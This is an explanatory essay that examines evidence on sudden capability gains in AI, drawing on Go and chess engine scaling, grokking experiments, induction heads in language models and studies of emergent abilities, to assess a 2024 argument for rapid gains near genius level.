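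Draws are very rare in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program, with different amounts of search. With no search, its rating is about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Examining 8 positions per move raises this to 3,063, which is among the world's top 500 players, and examining 512 raises it to 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. Each doubling of the positions examined adds about 110 points up to 8 positions, and about 240 points from 8 to 512.

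This probably happens because a search of two or four positions can rarely change the program's choice of move, even though it looks like the steepening that the 2024 argument predicts. The paper also found lower curves of similar shape for weaker networks, so any bend seems to depend on the amount of search and not on how the program compares with people.

The same paper shows why Elo ratings can mislead. They assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The researchers trained programs that beat KataGo by luring it into positions it misjudged, but human amateurs could easily beat those programs.

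All these tests vary a program's thinking time, whereas the 2024 post was about training. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using AlphaZero's method. For each amount of training compute, Jones recorded the best rating any network had reached. This rating is flat while play is random, then climbs 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute (about 150 per doubling), and flattens again at perfect play.

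Jones had wondered whether the line would show "spikes" where a network learned some key insight, but found none. The results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of games, as it would if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Jones thought this match might be a coincidence. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same kind of power law in Connect Four and Pentago, so the smoothness may not be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple.

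Training and search can also substitute for each other. In Hex, ten times the training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, so the measured effect of more search is at least a rough guide to the effect of more training.

### From master to champion

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* expresses doubt that doubling the training compute would turn a great physics professor into an Einstein. The nearest equivalent in chess is turning the world's hundredth-best player, rated around 2,650, into Carlsen at his peak. An ordinary master is rated about 2,300. The table shows how many times more compute it would take to close each gap, first at the average rate across programs and then on the two engines' curves.

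| Gap | Points | Average across programs | Stockfish 8 | Houdini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master to hundredth player | 350 | 28 times | 2.8 times | 4.3 times |
| Hundredth player to Carlsen's record | 232 | 9 times | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The post's intuition is right about chess, but only narrowly if we go by the engines' own curves. One doubling of computing power on Houdini's curve would raise the hundredth player's expected score against Carlsen from 21 to 36 per cent, and a second would put that player ahead. The computing power needed may be greater than this, because matches between two copies of one engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength. The faster copy finds nearly everything the slower one finds, and more. Engine ratings and human ratings also come from separate pools of players.

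An engine would therefore need three to nine times the compute to gain a lead as large as Carlsen's over the hundredth player, yet his brain was presumably no larger or faster than those of the other top players. This supports the post's claim that people with much the same inputs can differ as much as machines with very different ones. It doesn't support a threshold, because on the engines' curves the step from master to hundredth player takes about as much compute as the step from there to the top.

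### Why a single training run looks steeper

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, seems to have followed a different pattern. It learned Go from the rules alone, by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

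Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay on returns to further AI progress, uses the same run to estimate how much compute it took to cross the top human range. Between hours 15 and 40, the program rose from about 2,400 points, which the essay equates with the thousandth-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. That is over 1,100 points per doubling of compute. The essay converts this to about 4 standard deviations of human skill per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the one standard deviation between the post's professor and its Einstein would take less than a doubling.

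Redwood Research warns against this reading, and Jones's Hex experiments show why. Each training run followed an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep climb and a plateau. The best rating achievable with a given amount of compute rises more slowly than the steep part of any one run, because a large network early in training plays worse than a smaller one that has had the same compute. AlphaGo Zero's steep climb happened to pass through the human range. A second, larger version apparently needed more compute to reach the same ratings, but it reached 5,185 after 40 days. The essay's preferred estimate, which relies mainly on language models' exam results, is about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, crossing the post's gap would take about seven times the compute.

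*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) shows the plateau in a small chess system. Late in training, another nine hours added about 3 points to its rating. Letting it examine 400 positions per move instead of 64 still raised its rating from about 2,330 to 2,710.

### Better designs

Some design changes have improved play far more than a doubling of compute. Silver and colleagues tested two changes to AlphaGo's network on the same training data. Replacing the old layers with "residual" ones, which pass their input forward alongside their output, added over 600 points. Replacing the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions with a single network added about 600 more. At KataGo's rate of 240 points per doubling, each gain was equivalent to using nearly six times the compute. KataGo later needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs, according to *Accelerating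 Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

Of the results from games, these best support the post's premise about inputs. However, the gains came from inventions that changed how the programs learned, and nobody found those inventions by making a small change to a setting in a program that was already near champion level.

Chess software improved in smaller steps. *Useful data* includes a tournament in which every version from Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 15 played under the same time limits. Seven of the eight upgrades added between 32 and 96 points. The other, Stockfish 12, added 174 when it began using a neural network to judge positions. This fits Hanson's picture of many small insights and a few large ones. The small ones added up. On a 1997 home computer, Stockfish 8 would have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion, about nine years before the programs of the time reached that level on home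 computers.

### How long the crossing took

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program to 1957, though its sources for the early ratings are weak. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, and a program's rating first passed the human record in 2006, so crossing the human range took about 49 years. At the average pace Thompson and colleagues found, 37.6 rating points a year, a program would take about nine years to go from master level to the level of the hundredth-ranked player, and about six more to reach Carlsen's record rating.

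Go programs had passed beginner level by 1987, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) estimates that they took more than 30 years to cross the rest of the human range. In 1997, trainee professionals in Taiwan still gave the leading program a head start of 11 stones. By 2011 the best programs played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol the following March. By Silver and colleagues' ratings, it gained about 600 points in those five months, which would have taken about seven years at the earlier average of 84 points a year. AI Impacts estimates that crossing the human range took over 30 years in draughts and about 20 in StarCraft, a strategy video game.

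Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Christiano cites chess engines as an example of gradual progress, while Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a discontinuity. Both are right about the pace. But AlphaGo's jump came from deep neural networks and much more hardware, which would have produced a jump from whatever level Go programs had reached by then. It shows that a new method can take a program past the best humans within months, but not that the final gains needed to reach their level are easier than earlier ones.

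AlphaGo Zero's three days are weaker evidence for a jump without feedback because, like AlphaZero, it learned from its own earlier play.

### Winning and discovering

A steady rise in rating can still reverse who usually wins. A program 400 points behind the champion scores 9 per cent against it, and one 400 points ahead scores 91 per cent. Gaining those 800 points takes about 21 years at the average pace in chess, and about seven months at AlphaGo's pace between October 2015 and January 2017. Someone who looked only at wins and losses would see years of defeats and then consistent victories, even if the program improved at the same rate throughout. Credit for scientific discoveries can shift in the same way, because it goes to whoever is first.

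Science differs from games in ways that matter more to the 2024 argument. The rules of Go never change, and every game ends with a definite result. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from 4.9 million games in three days, while a physicist may wait years to learn whether a theory is right. Each game also starts afresh, so beating one opponent does not make the next easier to beat, and a capability cascade cannot show up in match results. Ratings are based only on a player's own games, so they don't measure how much a program's knowledge helps others. AI Impacts notes that Carlsen's record is probably higher because he could learn from chess engines.

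Particular skills can also change suddenly while the overall rating rises smoothly. AlphaGo Zero discovered standard corner sequences one after another and later dropped some for variations unknown to professionals. It was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn early.

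## Sudden learning during training: experiments on grokking

Other networks besides AlphaGo Zero have acquired particular skills suddenly. The best-studied case is grokking, the delayed and often abrupt switch from memorising training examples to solving new ones. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* does not describe how its "grokking cascade" would work, but experiments on small networks show how ordinary grokking works and how much more a cascade would require.

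### Arithmetic on a 97-hour clock

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained networks to fill the gaps in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 96 + 3 = 2. Dividing 1 by 2 gives 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The full division table has 9,312 entries. The researchers trained a small transformer on half of them and tested it on the other half. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network was not told that 5 comes after 4.

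The network answered its training examples almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps, each a small adjustment to its weights (the numbers a network learns). It made very little progress on unseen examples before 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to answer them almost perfectly. Anyone who stopped the run after 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise its training examples.

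Power and colleagues chose the settings of that run to emphasise the delay. The amount of data also mattered greatly. When the network learned from 25 to 30 per cent of another table, which covers ways of rearranging five objects, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data increased the number of steps needed by 40 to 50 per cent. Going from 25 to 30 per cent, a fifth more data, would therefore make learning five to eight times faster. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose almost together. The network also generalised only when the learning rate was within a roughly tenfold range.

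These results give some support to the 2024 post's premise about inputs. When two networks train for the same number of steps, a modest difference in data or settings can leave one with near-chance accuracy and the other with perfect accuracy. But the effect is strongest when the data are barely sufficient, and the successful network learns only to complete one table.

### The algorithm behind the jump

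In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It quickly memorised the training sums and began to solve the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

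The network had learned to add by rotation. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the values for a and b with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for sines, which gives the position of a + b on the circle. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by

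cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. When the researchers deleted everything except these frequencies from the network's output, its loss fell by 70 per cent. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher.

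Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the same network. They tracked hidden progress with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies count towards its answers, so it falls as the rotation algorithm develops. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

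For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, both fairly smoothly, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Between 9,400 and about 14,000, the network shed the memorised answers, and its loss on unseen sums then dropped suddenly. The rotation algorithm was in place before this drop, but the leftover memorised answers masked it.

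Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they defined both measures by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that researchers typically derive such measures afterwards. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), however, reports that a measure of the network's internal state predicted the time of grokking at least 8,800 steps ahead, and 12,370 on average, with a final error below 20 per cent in all ten runs. The networks had only one layer and were learning small tables, and the critical value of the measure differed between tasks.

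In these experiments, most of the useful learning happened before the sudden improvement that would trigger the 2024 post's audit. An earlier warning would have to come from measurements inside the network, and nobody has shown that the forecasting method works on a large model.

### Why the network takes so long

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe a competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms, one that memorises and one that generalises. Their account depends on weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The memorising circuit is quick to learn, but it needs more weight for every extra example. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but doesn't need more weight as examples are added. Once both exist, training can reduce the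 total penalty by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

Suppose, to simplify, that memorising takes one unit per example and the general rule takes 1,000 units in total. Memorising then takes fewer units below 1,000 examples, and the rule takes fewer above. Varma and colleagues predicted that datasets would have such a critical size, and tested two consequences that nobody had reported. When they took a network that had grokked and continued its training on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising and its test accuracy collapsed. When they trained a network on a dataset near the critical size, its test accuracy made a delayed jump to only 83 per cent. Correct predictions of such odd behaviour are strong evidence for the theory, at least in networks with weight decay.

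However, grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' most dramatic run. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, give examples of grokking in which the total size of the weights grows. They argue that the network starts in a "lazy" regime, in which it fits the data by recombining the random features it had before training. Later it enters a "rich" regime and learns features suited to the task. They controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large constant kept the network lazy for longer, and a small one eliminated the delay, even in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

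The two explanations are compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution, which weight decay can start or speed up. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

Researchers can also create or remove the delay almost at will. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits a straight line or flat surface to data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that amplifying the slowly changing part of the training signal can make grokking more than 50 times faster. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying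 very simple models of learning, interprets grokking as a result of badly chosen starting weights.

The long wait therefore comes mostly from the training set-up, and we can learn little from it about how capable a system must be before it jumps. A better set-up could produce a large one-off reduction in training time, as fixing any badly tuned system might, and this would apply to weak systems as well as strong ones.

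### Sudden learning without memorising

Learning can still be sudden without the delay. When Nanda and colleagues gave their network enough data, the losses on seen and unseen sums no longer separated, but both still fell sharply after a while.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sudden learning with fresh examples at every step, so the network had nothing to memorise. In one version of the task, each example is a random string of 50 bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of three particular bits are ones. The network has to learn which three, out of 19,600 possible triples. A network that has identified only two of them still does no better than chance, because the third can always reverse the answer.

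Most of the networks Barak and colleagues tried stayed near 50 per cent error for a long time, then quickly fell to zero. Before the drop, the weights on the relevant bits were growing steadily, by amounts too small to affect the error. The results don't fit a blind search that eventually gets lucky, because such a search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and in a million trials none did. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all the time before success.

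This is a clear case of steady progress inside a system causing a sudden change in what it can do, without self-improvement. The change is sudden because the task gives no credit for a partial answer. Some scientific problems may be similar, requiring several ideas that are useless until someone has all of them. A learner could work on such a problem for a long time without visible progress. However, the jump comes when the learner has the last idea needed for that particular problem, and different problems need different ideas.

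### Induction heads in language models

Language models also change abruptly early in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured how much earlier text in a passage improved the predictions of 34 transformers. They compared each model's loss on the 50th token (a word or part of a word) with its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

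During the same period, the models formed induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If a story has mentioned "Zoltan Brix" once, the model can predict "Brix" after the next "Zoltan", even if the name never appeared in its training data.

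In small models, deleting the induction heads removed much of the benefit of earlier text. One-layer models normally cannot form these heads, but they gained the benefit too when Olsson and colleagues changed the design to make the heads possible. For large models, the team had only a correlation, based on about 15 snapshots of each training run. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from somewhat larger models. Deleting the heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a task of learning new sequences, and severely weakened the performance of a model with 3 billion.

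The timing of the change may follow a simple rule. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the length of text the model reads at once, so doubling the length quadruples the time.

Of the sudden changes here, induction heads come closest to what a cascade would need, because a mechanism for using earlier text helps with almost any kind of writing. The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the models' overall loss. But it came in roughly the first 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training, when the model was far from expert at anything. The measured benefit of using earlier text then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues warn that this steady figure may hide further progress, because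 predictions of the 50th token also kept improving, and it is harder to keep the same advantage over a better baseline.

### Do large language models grok?

In the classic experiments, networks train on a small set of examples thousands of times. Language models usually train on each text about once, so they have less chance to memorise first and generalise later. Kumar and colleagues point out that grokking is impossible with unlimited fresh data, because performance on training and test examples is then the same.

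There is still some evidence of delays. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that models' ability to copy from earlier text rises abruptly, but only after the early fall in loss. Methods that speed up grokking also speed up or strengthen this ability. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied broader skills in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using ten snapshots from its main training run. They treated a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stable, and compared when this happened with when the model began to answer related test questions correctly.

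Li and colleagues found that the model grokked different material at different times rather than all at once. The loss levelled off sooner for some groups of texts than for others, and the delay before the model improved on related questions also varied. The model had to memorise many more examples before it improved at mathematics and programming than before it improved at common-sense questions. OLMoE sends each text through some of its specialised sub-networks, and the routes for related texts became more alike even after the loss on them had levelled off. Measures of these routes tracked test scores closely, with absolute correlations above 0.92 in all four subjects, while the training loss was a poor guide to scores in mathematics and programming.

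The sharp rises in some of their graphs are weaker evidence. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the date from which the model answered them consistently, so each group was bound to improve around its own date. They also had to give each snapshot some extra training before it could take the tests. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) that this makes it unclear how much of the effect came from the main training run.

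Muckatira and colleagues tested grammar instead. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, with no extra training for the test, and saved a snapshot every 100 steps. The models had to prefer a correct sentence to a nearly identical wrong one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to "Raymond is selling this sketches". The researchers sorted the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared in the training text.

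In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on the familiar phrases reached 80 per cent 100 to 900 steps earlier than accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the kind of grammar and the run. Dividing the same pairs at random did not reproduce the lag. But only six of the 67 available grammar tests met the team's conditions, and one of those showed no lag. An unfamiliar phrase also does not necessarily involve an unfamiliar rule, because the training data could have included other phrases that follow the same rule.

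Even the longest of these delays is far shorter than the thousandfold delay in the original experiment. The models learned different kinds of grammar at different times, but their overall loss fell smoothly. Hundreds of small jumps at scattered times can add up to a smooth curve, so a grokking cascade would need many of them to happen close together.

### Does learning one skill speed up others?

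Jumps would bunch together if each new skill made many others quicker to learn. The effect would depend heavily on how widely this help spread. If every new skill cut the training needed for each remaining one by 1 per cent, a hundred skills would reduce it to 37 per cent of the original amount, while cuts of 10 per cent would reduce it to less than a thirty-thousandth.

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measured how much learning easy operations helps a network learn hard ones. The team trained tiny transformers on operations with whole numbers, such as finding the largest, finding the median, or adding on a clock (where totals wrap around), and looked for the smallest network that could learn each one. Training on easy and hard operations together cut the size needed for the hard ones by a factor of two to seven. A network trained on those three operations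 mastered them in that order, in half the steps that addition took alone. Its internal representation of the numbers became orderly before its addition improved. Networks trained first on only the easy operations could also learn addition at a seventh of the usual size.

Learning one skill can therefore let a much smaller network learn another, without any self-improvement. A network too small to learn addition directly could learn it after learning an easier task, which is the kind of threshold effect the 2024 argument depends on.

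But learning one operation did not always help with another. Addition did not help with a similar operation that alternates addition and subtraction, although both were hard and their procedures were alike. The two needed different representations of the numbers. In another test, Both and colleagues shuffled the addition table so that its answers no longer followed any numerical pattern. Practice at finding the largest number and the median then made learning harder, and the network needed twice as many parameters as it did for the shuffled table alone. A cascade among the hardest scientific skills would require hard skills to help one another, but in these experiments the help came mainly from easier ones.

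Other kinds of learners show the same mix of help and interference. *Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) describes a model that builds large patterns from smaller ones it already knows. In a new environment that shares those patterns, it learns faster than a model with no prior learning, but in one that doesn't share them, it does worse at first. In *SCALAR* (2026), an AI system learned to explore a dungeon and fight orcs in a game. It won the hardest fight about 60 per cent of the time when its skills shared one or two layers of a network, and about 50 per cent when they shared none or all three. These gains are useful but far too small to start a cascade.

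A network can also learn skills in rapid succession when none of them helps it learn another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two independent tasks like Barak and colleagues', one appearing ten times as often as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one. In total, the rarer task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, although one might expect it to take ten times as long.

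The explanation is competition for the network's attention during training. In a simplified model, the share of each update that goes to skill i is

pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀),

where p is how often a skill appears, u is the part of it still to learn, and N₀ stands for wasted effort. If N₀ is close to zero and one skill is ten times as common as the other, the rare skill gets about 9 per cent of the updates at first. Once the network has learned the common skill, the rare one gets nearly all of them and progresses about 11 times as fast. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect. They also saw it when one task was built out of others, so the order in which skills appear cannot show whether one helped another. With many skills of more similar frequency, the sequence blurred into smoother curves.

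A more capable system sometimes learns several skills close together. Nanda and colleagues cite an earlier finding that AlphaZero quickly learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. Learning some of these concepts may have made others easier to learn, or AlphaZero's games against itself may have become good enough for it to learn several at once. The second explanation involves a feedback loop of the kind that the 2024 argument is meant to avoid.

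A true cascade in a language model should produce a series of bumps in the overall loss, at shorter and shorter intervals. Olsson and colleagues found one bump, when the induction heads formed, and no more during the rest of training.

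## Abilities that appear as models grow

A language model's overall loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly. Researchers first looked for such jumps by comparing fully trained models of different sizes. If large models gain abilities that smaller ones showed no sign of, a company could train a slightly larger model and find it far more capable than anyone had predicted.

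### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper lists dozens of examples and the training compute, in arithmetic operations, at which each appeared. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got almost no three-digit sums right. The 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, did much better. Four- and five-digit sums required the 175-billion-parameter version, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, about 13 times as many.

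Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, then did better than chance when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so greater scale was enough. But the next smaller PaLM used only about an eighth of that compute, and nobody had trained a model in between, so the ability could have grown gradually over that range.

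Wei and colleagues also checked six tasks on which small models scored close to chance. Among those models, the loss on the correct answers already fell as size increased, although scores did not improve.

### Scoring a sum by the digit

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring method creates many of the jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the model's loss on each digit falls steadily as models grow. The chance of getting one digit right is e^(−loss). If mistakes are independent,

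chance that the whole answer is right = e^(−5 × loss),

expected number of wrong digits = 5 × (1 − e^(−loss)).

The table applies these formulas to six imaginary models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Loss per digit | Digits right | Wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 4.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 2.8 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.6 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.9 | 37% |
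| 0.1 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.2 | 78% |

On a test of 100 sums, the weakest model would almost certainly score zero and the next about 2. Grading only whole answers would make the ability seem to appear at the third model, even though counting wrong digits would show improvement from the start.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models. Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. When the team added more test questions, even the smallest models got some whole answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

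The team also produced apparent jumps on purpose. They trained networks to reconstruct small pictures, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They also noted that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family that a search through them would probably turn up some jumps by chance.

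Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps never happen, and partial credit has its own faults. A model that answers 1,350 when the sum is 8,350 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a test of unscrambling words. The number of corrections an answer needed fell at first as models grew, then levelled off, and it was a poor guide to how many words a model got completely right. A score may improve smoothly because it measures something easier than the ability people care about.

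### Abilities that begin below a given loss

Some jumps in ability remain when the tests are scored differently. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of test questions, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. Loss is therefore a better measure of progress than size. This also explains how LLaMA-13B, a Meta model trained on more and better text, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

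On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then the scores began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures, including the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. A model that gives each of four options a 25 per cent chance scores

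0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

and lower is better. Weak models improved towards 0.75 as their loss fell, but a model can do that just by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses. None did better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, though scores climbed gradually after it, without a jump. The shared threshold is also less striking than it looks, because the four tests are two kinds of test in two languages. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that training text and that way of dividing it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

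### The same training with different results

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size that differed only in random details such as starting weights. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

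The share of successful runs rose fairly gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. If the chance of success at five successive sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the average over many runs climbs in even steps. But someone who trains only one network per size will probably see a few failures followed by successes and conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

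The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, each network's loss on the digit it found hardest, so strict scoring did not cause the split. They also found a true threshold. No network with a single layer could do the longer sums, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which a typical run succeeded.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the team took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then retrained 80 copies of the version with 500 million parameters on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to zero because it could not answer in the required form. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all scored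 around chance or better. Every copy of the version with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded when questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture.

The two groups of copies differed mainly in exam technique. The team thinks that learning the multiple-choice format causes the jumps on MMLU in general. That probably doesn't fully explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start in their experiments.

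When an ability appears during a training run is also random. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One test was whether a model could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the small models never learned to do this. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but at different points in training, and larger models learned it sooner on average. When a model did learn, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved snapshot and the next.

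Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to a few attention heads that had learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the earlier model gained most of the missing ability. It already had the rest of what it needed. In this small, well-understood case, a minor internal change had a large effect on one ability without self-improvement.

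*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* compares a great professor and Einstein to two random draws, and these experiments partly support that comparison. The runs differed even less than the two people, since they had the same size, data and settings, yet one could do the task and another could not. But the runs differed in particular skills and hardly at all in general quality. The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 Qwen runs had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups. Einstein's advantage, if the post is right, was much broader than one skill.

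Companies usually train their largest model once. If it has an ability the previous model lacked, luck may be part of the reason. The previous model might have had the ability too if its training had started from different random weights.

### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Overall loss hides these changes because it averages over a huge number of skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a procedure for addition. A model either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently needed pieces first. The share of predictions that depend on the kth most common piece is proportional to k^(−(α + 1)). A model that has learned the first n pieces still does badly on all the rarer ones, and adding up their shares gives

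loss = lowest possible loss + constant × n^(−α).

If the number of skills or facts a model can learn grows in proportion to its size, loss falls smoothly with size, following a power law, even though each one is learned in a sudden jump.

Michaud and colleagues showed this with 500 versions of the hidden-bits puzzle that Barak and colleagues used. The versions' frequencies followed the power law above with α = 0.4, so the most common version made up about 35 per cent of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05 per cent. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Learning the hundredth version reduced a network's overall loss by only about a two-thousandth of the possible range.

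Results on real language are less clear-cut. In the Pythia models, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained, the loss on some words dropped suddenly at one size, but on most words it improved at several sizes, as if each prediction drew on several skills. Liu and colleagues, who described the domino effect, note that this model of discrete skills predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. Discrete skills are a plausible but far from established explanation of smooth scaling.

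Averaging scores across many tests hides jumps on individual tests. Suppose a model's score on each of 100 tests leaps from 0 to 100 per cent at a different level of compute, and these levels are spread evenly over a thousandfold range on a logarithmic scale. With each doubling of compute, the model then passes about ten more tests, so its average score rises steadily by about ten percentage points.

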